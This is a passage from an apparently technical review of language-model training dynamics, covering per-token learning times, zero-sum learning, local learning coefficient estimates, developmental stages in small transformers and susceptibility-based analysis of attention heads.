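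Published scaling laws are mixed evidence for the quantization model. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit had exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. From the model-size exponent, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which is fairly close. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit has exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, and the quantization model's prediction of 0.26 for data is much too low. Liu and colleagues point out that nearly equal exponents fit the Domino model better, but they do not claim that it fully describes scaling. An error in one fitting program changed which theory looked better, so exponents alone are a poor test of whether models learn in separate steps.

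### A learning time for every token

Wang and colleagues avoided the need to define skills by measuring tokens directly. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the loss of each validation token:

ℓ_i(a) ≈ post_i + Δ_i [1 − σ(λ_i (a − τ_i))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

As before, a is the number of steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The loss on token i falls by Δ_i in total and ends at post_i. The fall is half complete at the learning time τ_i, and a larger λ_i makes it steeper. The speed of the fall is a pulse that peaks at τ_i and is close to zero far from it.

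The study comprised more than 110 training runs, divided among three questions:

- To vary training steps, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.
- To vary the amount of data, they trained a model with 290 million parameters in 50 runs, on 1 to 35 billion tokens. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.
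- To vary model size, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each on 10 billion tokens.

The learning-time spectrum, p(τ), records what fraction of tokens has each learning time. Wang and colleagues also shifted all the pulses to the same centre and averaged them into one shared pulse, g. If every token followed this pulse, the speed at which average loss falls would be

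−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ.

This operation, a convolution, places a copy of the shared pulse at each learning time and adds the copies. If twice as many tokens have learning times near step 10,000 as near step 20,000, the average loss falls about twice as fast near step 10,000.

For all three quantities, the spectrum was approximately a power law, with many early learning times and a long tail of late ones. The speed reconstructed from the spectrum closely followed the real one. We would expect a power-law spectrum under the quantization model. For example, with α = 0.5, excess loss proportional to S^(−1/3) requires a spectrum proportional to τ^(−4/3), so about 22 times fewer tokens have their drop at a step ten times later in training.

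Wang and colleagues report figures for the reconstruction's accuracy only for much smaller models, with 19 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens. They tried four combinations of training data and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. R², the share of the variation in the speed that the reconstruction accounts for, was 0.955, 0.971, 0.988 and 0.955. For the large runs, the evidence is that the plotted curves agree closely.

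### How much of the match comes from the fitting

Part of the agreement is nearly automatic. Average loss is the mean of the token losses, so the mean of the fitted curves will follow it if the fits have no overall bias, whether or not the individual losses really fall in steps. Sorting the tokens by learning time adds no assumption either, because the formula is exact for the fitted curves if each group has its own average pulse. The claim that one average pulse works for every group, however, could have failed.

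Wang and colleagues checked this by dividing the tokens into 40 groups by learning time, and the groups' average pulses looked much alike. They also compared seven kinds of text, including web pages, mathematics and code. For each kind, the typical size of the drop was within 5 per cent of the overall median, and its steepness was within 16 per cent. After adjusting for size, the average pulses had almost identical shapes. But averages over thousands of tokens can agree even when individual tokens differ widely.

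A shared pulse would still be interesting, because Nam and colleagues' equations don't predict one. In their model, a skill that appears ten times later also takes ten times longer to complete, so aligned pulses would have very different widths. In the Domino model, every skill takes the same time to complete, so the pulses would match. On that reading, Wang and colleagues' result favours the Domino model's account of learning times.

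Noise is another possible explanation. When a token's loss fluctuates around a slow decline, the best-fitting sigmoid may fit a chance change between two checkpoints. The width of such a change depends on the noise and the spacing of checkpoints, and should not grow with the learning time. Wang and colleagues retrained the model with different random seeds and showed examples of tokens whose drops recurred at similar times. They also showed 50 clear examples from across training, but chose them for their strong signal. They published the curves of a million tokens, so others can test whether a straight decline or two separate drops would fit as well as one sigmoid.

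Rising losses cause a different problem, because the spectrum counts every token once, whichever way its loss moved. Wang and colleagues allowed Δ_i to be negative, so the fits include tokens whose losses went up. If at some stage the loss falls by 1 nat on 60 tokens and rises by 1 nat on 40 others, the spectrum includes 100 learning times, although the total loss has fallen by only 20 nats. The shared pulse compensates for this if the proportion of rising losses stays the same throughout training. If rises became more common later, the reconstructed loss would fall too fast near the end. The good match suggests that the proportion was fairly steady, but we can infer little from it about how many losses rose.

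The median drop in a token's loss was about 0.8 nats, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by 2.3, for example from 0.2 to 0.45. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the model has gained an ability it lacked before. Several abilities can also contribute to predicting one token, and a single sigmoid may not separate them. One ability can also improve predictions of many tokens at once, as copying does when induction heads form. The spectrum therefore shows when predictions improve, but not how many separate things the model learned.

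The best evidence that the timing shapes the curve comes from the synthetic arithmetic problems, where Wang and colleagues controlled the difficulty and found that changing its distribution changed the curve. When problems of all ten lengths were equally common, the model learned short ones first, and the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of a power law. Like parity, though, these problems make learning look discrete by design. Each has one correct answer out of 23, so the loss starts near 3.1 nats, the value for guessing, and drops towards zero once the model can solve the problem. The researchers also tested the idea by reshaping training data according to learning time, but those experiments belong with other interventions on the data.

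### Why learning times might follow a power law

The quantization model assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law. Wang and colleagues suggest that this power law comes from the hierarchical structure of language. Simple patterns combine into more complex ones, so each higher level has more possible patterns, but each pattern is more specific and occurs less often.

Suppose each level has four times as many patterns as the level below it, and each pattern is an eighth as common. Each level then accounts for half as much text as the one below. If a pattern that is eight times rarer takes eight times longer to learn, then every eightfold increase in steps lets the model learn one more level and halves the excess loss. Excess loss therefore falls as the number of steps to the power −1/3, since 8^(−1/3) = 1/2. Having four times as many patterns, each an eighth as common, corresponds to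 α = 0.5 in the quantization model.

The order in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned tokens is consistent with such a hierarchy. On average, it learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages first, then those in mathematics and factual knowledge, and later those in reasoning and code. It also learned common tokens before rare ones. However, the power law follows only if both ratios are constant from level to level, and these patterns do not show that either one is.

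Other researchers have derived scaling laws from the structure of data. In Hutter's theory of learning curves (2021), which Michaud and colleagues consider the closest to their own, a model learns a feature as soon as it has seen one example. If feature frequencies follow a power law, the average error also falls as a power law, but the error varies widely between training sets. The quantization model requires many examples per skill, which makes the curve less variable. According to Wang and colleagues, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied power-law learning curves on data from an artificial hierarchical grammar, and Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used data generated from random graphs.

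These artificial datasets let researchers choose the structure and see what scaling law results. A harder test is to measure the structure of real text and calculate the exponent from it, without fitting anything to the loss curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues attempt this in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (2026).

### When gains on some tokens cost others

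All the sums so far treat skills as independent, so learning one does not affect the others. This cannot hold when a network has more skills to learn than it can represent separately. In another of Liu and colleagues' simulations, each skill was a random direction in parameter space, and there were more skills than dimensions. The directions overlapped, so progress on a common skill could reverse progress on a rare one, and performance on some skills ended up worse than guessing. The overlap also changed the scaling law. With frequencies proportional to 1/k, or α = 0, the quantization and Domino models both give an exponent of zero for model size. The simulation gave about 0.34, which is close to the published values for language models, but the researchers did not show that the match is more than a coincidence.

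Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, looked for such conflicts in language models. They trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and added two public OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. On a plot with logarithmic axes, each loss curve consisted of two nearly straight parts, with an abrupt slowdown between them after about 4,000 to 6,000 steps. They called this loss deceleration. After it, the loss at step T is approximately

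L(T) = L_d (t_d / T)^r,

where t_d is the step at which the slowdown happens, L_d the loss at that point and r the rate of improvement afterwards. This formula was typically within 1 per cent of the final loss. In the smallest model, L_d was 4.05 nats and r was 0.013, so doubling the number of steps cut the loss by 0.9 per cent. In the largest, L_d was 2.64 nats and r was 0.053, and doubling the steps cut it by 3.6 per cent. Larger models therefore did better mainly because they reached a lower loss before slowing down and improved faster afterwards.

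Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which improvements on some tokens come at the expense of others. They recorded how the loss on each token changed between step t and step 2t, and measured how far the changes cancelled:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|.

If the loss falls by 0.5 nats on one token and rises by 0.3 on another, the net change is 0.2 out of a total movement of 0.8, so D is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. D is 0 when all the losses move in the same direction and 1 when the changes cancel completely. If M is the average absolute change per token, the average loss changes by exactly M(1 − D).

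During the slowdown, M, the average size of the change in a token's loss, fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats. This alone would slow the improvement in average loss by a factor of 1.5. D, the fraction of these changes that cancelled out, rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow the improvement by a factor of 10. Mircea and colleagues concluded that cancellation was the main cause of the slowdown. These figures mean that the loss on a typical token still changed by 0.5 nats while the average loss improved by only 0.025 nats.

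This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each token's loss drops once and then stays flat. But the tenfold figure follows from an identity, so it does not by itself establish a cause. Single-token losses fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint, and these fluctuations count towards M. If the fluctuations stayed at about 0.5 nats while real progress slowed for some other reason, D would approach 1 even if no token's improvement had harmed another. Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints far apart, which reduces the effect of brief oscillations but does not remove it.

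They also measured how strongly the gradients of individual tokens oppose each other, which does not depend on changes between checkpoints. This opposition was high from the start and peaked at about the time of the slowdown. It is better evidence that tokens pull the parameters in different directions. Some opposition is unavoidable, because when two different words can follow the same context, their gradients always oppose each other, and at the best possible prediction they cancel exactly on average. Strong opposition can therefore mean either that a model has little left to learn about such a context or that it lacks the capacity to improve on both tokens at once.

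Repeated training runs, like those of Chang and colleagues, could help separate real conflicts from noise. Averaging each token's loss over several runs before calculating D would cancel most of the chance fluctuations and leave the conflicts that recur in every run.

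## Measuring the landscape: the local learning coefficient in small transformers

The loss at a checkpoint doesn't show how many nearby parameter values would predict equally well, a property called degeneracy. Olsson and colleagues expected the formation of induction heads to correspond to a very large feature of the loss landscape. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such features by estimating degeneracy throughout the training of two small transformers. Their estimates rose and fell in stages, most of which coincided with changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure. This suggests a link between degeneracy and development, but the theory behind it describes a different kind of learning, and the estimates depend on settings that are hard to choose.

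### Counting low-loss parameters

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted one of SLT's central quantities to single points in a neural network's loss landscape and proposed a way to estimate it.

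Take a local minimum θ*, where no nearby point has a lower loss, and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, their volume V(ε) shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). This leaves about 71 per cent of the volume if the LLC is 1/2, but only about a thousandth if it is 10. With the higher LLC, getting closer to the minimum therefore requires specifying the parameters much more exactly.

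The simplest cases have one parameter w:

- If the loss above the minimum is w², the low-loss settings run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
- If it is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.
- If the loss does not depend on w, the length stays the same, so the LLC is 0.

When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate parameters, their contributions to the LLC add. A loss of w₁² + w₂² + w₃² has an LLC of 3/2, and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. If a model has d parameters and the loss is quadratic in each, the LLC is d/2. The LLC is therefore a little like a count of the parameters in use, with each contributing at most a half.

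The LLC can be lower than d/2 even when every parameter affects the loss. Suppose the loss is (u + v)². Changing either parameter alone from a minimum raises the loss, but raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not. The low-loss settings form a strip along the line u + v = 0, with a fixed length and a width proportional to √ε, so the LLC is 1/2. If we use the sum and difference of u and v as coordinates, the loss is quadratic in the sum and does not depend on the difference. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof by Lau and colleagues that smooth changes of coordinates like this never alter the LLC.

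The two-parameter network from the solvable models, with loss ½(s − ab)², is another example. If s = 1, the best solutions form the curve ab = 1, and the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on it. If s = 0, the best solutions form the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. The LLC there is still 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2, so the volume shrinks slightly more slowly. The theory is named after singularities like this crossing.

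### What curvature misses

Researchers usually describe the landscape around a point with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. Changing the loss from w² to 100w² multiplies the curvature by 100 but leaves the LLC at 1/2, because the low-loss interval becomes ten times shorter at every ε, which changes the constant c but not the exponent.

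The Hessian also cannot distinguish a quartic direction from a flat one, because the second derivative at the minimum is zero in both. Hoogland and colleagues compare w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, which has an LLC of 1/2, with w₁²w₂⁴, which has an LLC of 1/4. Both Hessians are zero at the origin.

The two kinds of measure also diverged in a trained model. In one of Hoogland and colleagues' transformers, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until about step 40,000. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages. The researchers had defined those boundaries using the LLC, so this result shows that the measures differ, but not that the LLC is the better guide to what the model is learning.

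### Why degeneracy might affect learning

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It gives every setting a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrives. The total probability of a region depends on how well its parameters fit the data and on how much volume the good ones occupy. Watanabe's free-energy formula combines the two:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

Here n is the number of training examples, and L and λ are the loss and LLC at the region's minimum. The region's probability is proportional to e^(−F), so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

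Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 nats lower than solution A and an LLC higher by 10. B has the lower free energy when

0.01n > 10 ln n,

which happens once n passes about 9,100. The change is abrupt. After 8,000 examples, the formula favours A by about 19,000 to 1, and after 10,000 it favours B by about 2,700 to 1. (These odds leave out the formula's smaller terms.) A Bayesian learner could therefore jump from a simpler solution to a more complex and more accurate one, even though it received data at a steady rate. If two solutions have the same loss, it prefers the one with the lower LLC, a principle on which *Patterning* (2026) builds a method for shaping what models learn.

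Language models, however, learn by stochastic gradient descent, which moves a single set of parameters along a path and cannot compare the volumes of distant regions. Hoogland and colleagues treat the Bayesian account as an analogy, citing an earlier study of small autoencoders by Chen and colleagues (2023). In that study, both Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent went through rapid transitions, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. This makes the analogy plausible, but no general theory yet connects the two processes.

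### Estimating the LLC

Exact LLCs are hard to obtain even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), for example, derives upper limits instead of exact values. For larger networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by changing the parameters at random, with a preference for low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

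λ̂ = nβ (E[L(θ)] − L(θ*)).

The average E is over settings θ drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²).

In a degenerate landscape, many random changes leave the loss low, so the estimate is small. The estimator is correct in the simplest cases. If γ is negligible, the loss rises on average by 1/(2nβ) for a quadratic direction and 1/(4nβ) for a quartic one, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4.

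Researchers sample the settings using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, as in training, but adds random noise and a pull back towards θ*.

The factor nβ sets the temperature. A smaller value means a higher temperature, at which the sampler accepts larger rises in loss. Lau and colleagues set nβ to n/ln n, but for large n this requires very small steps, long sampling runs and large batches. Hoogland and colleagues recommend m/ln m instead, where m is the batch size used in sampling. For their language model, m was 100 and nβ was 21.7. (For their other model they used 66.7, although the rule gives about 148.)

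An estimate of 100 at nβ = 21.7, which is about the right order of magnitude for their language model, means that the sampled parameter settings had an average loss about 4.6 nats above the checkpoint's. The learning coefficient is defined in the limit of ever smaller rises in loss, and 4.6 nats is far from that limit. In practice, the estimate measures how much fairly large random changes to the model's parameters raise its loss.

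The localization setting γ controls how strongly the sampler is pulled back towards the checkpoint. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can escape to places with lower loss, and the estimate may become negative. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as sampling enough space to capture the volume of the minimum without including nearby minima.

A strong pull creates a different problem. For a loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature, the estimator gives

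½ nβh / (nβh + γ).

For the language model, γ was 100. A direction with h = 100 therefore contributes 0.48, close to the correct 1/2, but one with h = 1 contributes only 0.09. The estimate depends on curvature, even though the LLC does not. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), which applies these methods to much larger models, points out that the estimator had lacked a reference for how far sampling may move the parameters.

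Checkpoints taken during training are also usually not minima, which poses a further difficulty. At a saddle point, such as those where the solvable models slow down, some nearby settings have a lower loss, so the definition of the LLC does not apply. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when γ was large enough, but they consider it an open problem why the method works at such checkpoints.

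*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids what it calls an "ad-hoc localizing term" by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far predictions move from the checkpoint's. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is always a minimum. But it measures something different from the loss, since a change to the parameters can alter predictions without making them worse.

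### Five stages in a language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with 3.4 million parameters, made up of two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They trained it for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate, on about 5 billion tokens from part of the Pile. They also trained a transformer with MLPs and about 52,000 parameters on in-context linear regression, the task used in the solvable models of attention. Each regression prompt had up to eight inputs of four numbers each. Estimating the LLC for the main language model took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about six for training it.

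They smoothed the LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. Both models went through five stages (LM1 to LM5 for the language model and LR1 to LR5 for the regression model).

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Changes found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions; learns common longer sequences |
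| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning score improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None identified |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero, the best answer without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns regression from the examples in the prompt |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
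| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None identified |

The losses are in nats for the language model and squared error for the regression model, so they can't be compared directly. The LLC rose by 26.4 in LM1, about what 53 additional quadratic directions would contribute. In the estimator, this means that random changes to the parameters raised the average loss by about 1.2 nats more at the end of LM1 than at its start (26.4/21.7).

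The evidence for what happened in each stage is fairly direct. The model's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies of the training text at the end of LM1, when their cross-entropy with those frequencies was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Until then, setting the position information to zero had almost no effect on predictions, but from LM2 onwards it made them worse. During LM2, the model became much better at completing common three- and four-token sequences.

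The induction circuit formed more gradually than the division into stages implies. Near the start of LM2, the future induction heads were already beginning to read from the parts of the residual stream that the future previous-token heads write to. Two first-layer heads then attended more and more to the previous token throughout LM3 and LM4, while the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose during LM4. This agrees with the evidence that the circuit's parts develop before their combined effect is visible.

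The researchers found no significant change in LM5, even though the loss fell almost as much as in LM4. They noted that their LLC estimates were noisy late in training and that their measures may have missed other changes.

The division into stages depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is taken against steps or their logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must be to count as a plateau. The start and end of LM3 are less sensitive to the last two choices because the LLC changes direction there. The boundary between LM1 and LM2 is less certain because the LLC rises on both sides of it. Hoogland and colleagues think their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens may have made the plateau at this boundary more prominent.

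They trained each model five times, with different random starting points and batches. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five language models, while LM5 split into two stages in three of them. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5.

The researchers looked for changes in the models after finding the stage boundaries. Because the stages are long and there are many possible measures, some changes are likely to match a stage by chance, so repetition does not establish that the match between stages and structures is meaningful. Similar changes in behaviour can also accompany different changes in the LLC. A one-layer language model began to use positions and common sequences at step 900, as the two-layer model did, but its LLC had already fallen between steps 400 and 900, making step 900 its second stage boundary. The researchers did not investigate that fall closely.

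The free-energy formula does not explain the timing either, at least with the estimated LLCs. During LM4, the loss fell by 0.40 and the LLC rose by 8.62. Counting each training sequence as one example, the formula would favour the new solution after only about 100 examples, but the model had trained on 850,000 sequences before LM4 began. For the formula to match this, the LLC would have had to rise by about 25,000. A rise that large is conceivable in a model with 3.4 million parameters if the estimator misses most of the shallow directions. Otherwise, something else must have delayed the stage, such as the slow growth of parts that are useful only together.

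### Stages in which the LLC falls

In LR3 and LR4, the regression model's loss on typical prompts kept falling slightly while the LLC fell by 56 in total, so the model was becoming simpler by this measure as it improved. But it was also getting worse on inputs much larger than those it usually saw in training.

One likely cause is a change in layer normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate of the residual stream by a learned weight. In the final normalisation layer, many of these weights shrank to almost zero. When a weight is zero, the parameters applied to that coordinate next no longer affect the output. Each such parameter lowers the LLC by 1/2 if the loss previously depended on it quadratically, so a fall of 44.1 in LR4 would correspond to about 88 parameters. Some attention heads also began to attend to fixed positions regardless of the input, which can make other parameters irrelevant.

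This account is incomplete. The argument requires the weights to be exactly zero, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know how small they must be in practice or whether these changes explain the whole fall. They also trained the regression model without weight decay, so no explicit penalty pushed the weights towards zero.

The Bayesian analogy does not explain these stages well. The solution after LR4 had both a lower loss and a lower LLC than the one before LR3, so the free-energy formula favours it at any number of examples. A Bayesian learner should never have settled on the earlier solution. Gradient descent could have found the earlier solution first because it was easier to reach from the starting point. The usual saddle-to-saddle theories do not explain the fall in LLC either, since they describe networks that become more complex.

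The learning rate may also have contributed. It rose until step 250,000, through all of LR3 and more than half of LR4, then fell for the rest of training. Larger steps make it harder for parameters to stay where small changes raise the loss sharply, so they could push a model towards more degenerate regions. Training the same model with a different schedule would help test this.

The language model's LLC fell by only 1.57 during stage LM3, but all five training runs had a stage in which it fell. Hoogland and colleagues suggested that this stage might involve interactions between attention heads, which a single LLC for the whole model cannot measure.

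### One head at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same language model again in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using two refinements of the LLC. For the weight-refined LLC, they vary only one component, such as an attention head, and hold every other parameter fixed. For the data-refined LLC, they use the loss on a chosen kind of text. Combined, the two refinements can measure, for example, how sensitive the loss on computer code is to changes in one head.

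They sorted the 16 heads by behaviour into two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and eleven "multigram" heads. Multigrams are common token sequences, possibly with gaps, such as "neither ... nor". The heads' weight-refined LLC curves looked similar at first but later diverged, and clustering the curves automatically gave the same groups as sorting the heads by behaviour. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher LLCs, and heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower ones.

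The LLC therefore reflects something about what a head does. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in a larger model, because this model had only 16 heads and the multigram group contained every head that did not fit another type.

The two induction heads had nearly the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC when measured on code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore predicted that this head would specialise in repeated patterns common in code. When they removed each head in turn, the tokens whose losses rose most involved punctuation and special characters more often for this head than for the other. The LLC curves also suggested that this head formed several thousand steps after the other, and ablations across checkpoints supported that order.

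The refined measurements also showed changes that were not visible in the whole model's LLC. The researchers measured each head's data-refined LLC on text distributed according to a one-layer model's predictions. This text contains mostly simpler patterns. From LM3 onwards, these values fell for the first-layer multigram heads. One possible explanation is that these heads were giving up simple multigrams to support second-layer heads.

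Ablations were consistent with this. At step 8,500, removing one of these first-layer heads affected various multigrams. By the end of training, removing one mainly affected closing brackets, as did removing a particular second-layer head. The researchers then replaced only what the first-layer multigram heads passed to that second-layer head. This hurt predictions of nested brackets, but by the end of training it had little effect on brackets that were not nested. These heads appear to form a circuit for more complex multigrams, which begins to develop around the end of LM3 and is still changing in LM5. At least some of the model's development in the unexplained fifth stage was therefore a reorganisation of existing heads.

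The bracket result is stronger evidence than the match between stages and structures, because researchers used the LLC to identify a possible change that they could then test with ablations. But the ablations confirm the circuit without showing that the LLC values are accurate. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check those values in a transformer, and they are more confident in the ranking of the heads by LLC than in the values themselves.

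### Susceptibilities

Data-refined LLCs require a separate measurement for each kind of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead measured how a head responds to a small change in the mixture of data, which they call a susceptibility. If h is the share of new data, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h at h = 0.

Here φ is the rise in loss when only the head's parameters are changed, and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the sampled changes. The susceptibility is approximately proportional to the rate at which the head's weight-refined LLC changes as the data changes.

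Researchers can calculate it without changing the data, because it equals a negative covariance. For a single token in a given context,

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. Suppose two random changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.1 and 0.3 nats. If they raise the loss on a repeated name by 0.5 and 1.5 nats, χ is −0.04. If they lower the loss on another token by 0.2 and 0.4 nats, χ is +0.02. After subtracting each head's average, Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token.

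They calculated susceptibilities on many tokens for every head in the same small language model, then used principal component analysis to find which heads responded together. The first component accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It was nearly the same for all the heads and mainly separated the starts of words from their ends.

The second component separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads in all four training runs, so the separation is unlikely to be due to chance. But the circuit was a small part of what the method measured, since the component accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second. The circuit would have been harder to recognise without earlier work on induction heads.

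Susceptibilities correlated very little with the changes in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. But if a negative susceptibility means that a head helps predict a token, we might expect removing the head to hurt that prediction. The two measures need not agree, because ablation is a much larger change than sampling near the checkpoint, and other heads may compensate for it. Still, given the weak correlation, researchers should test this interpretation of negative susceptibilities separately for each structure they find.

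Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities to follow the model through training. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They plotted the tokens in low dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep points with similar values close together, and compared checkpoints at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

The points form a long, thin shape because one component accounts for most of the variance. During LM4, the shape thickens as tokens that induction can predict separate from the ends of words. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. The picture therefore shows the formation of the induction circuit, which researchers had already studied in this model.

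It also revealed a group of tokens they had not noticed before. These were spaces and other spacing tokens that followed runs of spacing tokens, and they had separated from the rest by step 9,000. By the end of training, they were arranged roughly by the length of the preceding run. Wang, Baker and colleagues called this group the "spacing fin" and suggested that the model had developed a way of counting spaces.

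This is a useful lead, since the researchers did not choose the pattern in advance and the overall picture was similar in four training runs. But it does not show that the model counts spaces. The tokens might fall in the same order if the model became more confident that another space would follow as a run of spaces got longer. The vocabulary also contained many separate space tokens, which probably made the group more prominent, and UMAP can distort distances between groups. Wang, Baker and colleagues have not worked out the mechanism, including which heads, if any, track the number of spaces.

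## Comparing landscape measurements with circuits in larger models

In the small transformers, researchers first used the LLC to divide training into stages and then looked for circuits that had changed in each stage. A stricter test is to identify a circuit by interventions alone and then check whether the landscape changes where and when that circuit forms. Researchers have measured the landscape of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and a study of the one-billion-parameter model includes such a test. In that test, curvature and causal effects changed together, but mostly because both followed a trend shared by the whole model.

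### LLC estimates and compression

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so estimates have to be checked against something else. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses compression. If many nearby parameter settings predict equally well, it should be possible to store the parameters less precisely without making the predictions much worse.

They rounded every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, a method called quantization, and looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. For a tolerance of ε and a model with d parameters, a rough argument from the volume formula gives the number of bits needed per parameter as

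b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

A higher LLC should therefore require finer rounding, and in the Pythia models, checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs did need it. The relation was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98), but the fit excluded checkpoints from the rest of training.

This is useful evidence that the estimates put a model's checkpoints in a sensible order, but it is a weaker test of the formula. At a tolerance of 0.5 nats, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and the LLC cannot exceed d/2, so the formula gives at most half a bit per parameter, while even the coarsest rounding in the experiment takes two. The LLC and the required precision also both rose during training, so many other quantities that rise during training would have fitted well too. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true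 LLCs.

### Clusters of tokens

An LLC for the whole model doesn't show which predictions or components are involved. Susceptibilities are more specific. They measure how each attention head responds when a token, together with its context, gets more weight in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated them for 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of the Pile, using a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

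Researchers linked each token to the tokens with the most similar susceptibilities, then searched for clusters with low conductance, meaning that few of a cluster's links lead outside it. They found 510 clusters that they could interpret. One contains words that start a sentence, such as "Finally" and "Thus". Others contain the exponent 2 in formulas, opening brackets in functions such as p(n), or commas in lists of email addresses. This method improves on inspecting UMAP plots because the clusters do not depend on how a plot arranges the points.

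Gordon and colleagues also propose an explanation for the clusters. Singular value decomposition, which Saxe and colleagues used to split a linear network's task into modes, can also split the probabilities of tokens given their contexts. A token's susceptibilities are then a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they should be close together. Calculating the modes of real text would require the true probability of every continuation, so any link between a particular cluster and a mode is still a hypothesis.

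Half of the clusters matched a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activations into separate, ideally interpretable features. The match is more impressive because the autoencoders had been trained on a different model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, meaning that tokens grouped together in the small model tend to be grouped together in larger ones. However, the comparison could not reveal groups that only the larger models have. A cluster is also only a list of tokens that a model seems to treat alike, so finding the circuit behind it takes further work.

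### A circuit found without the landscape

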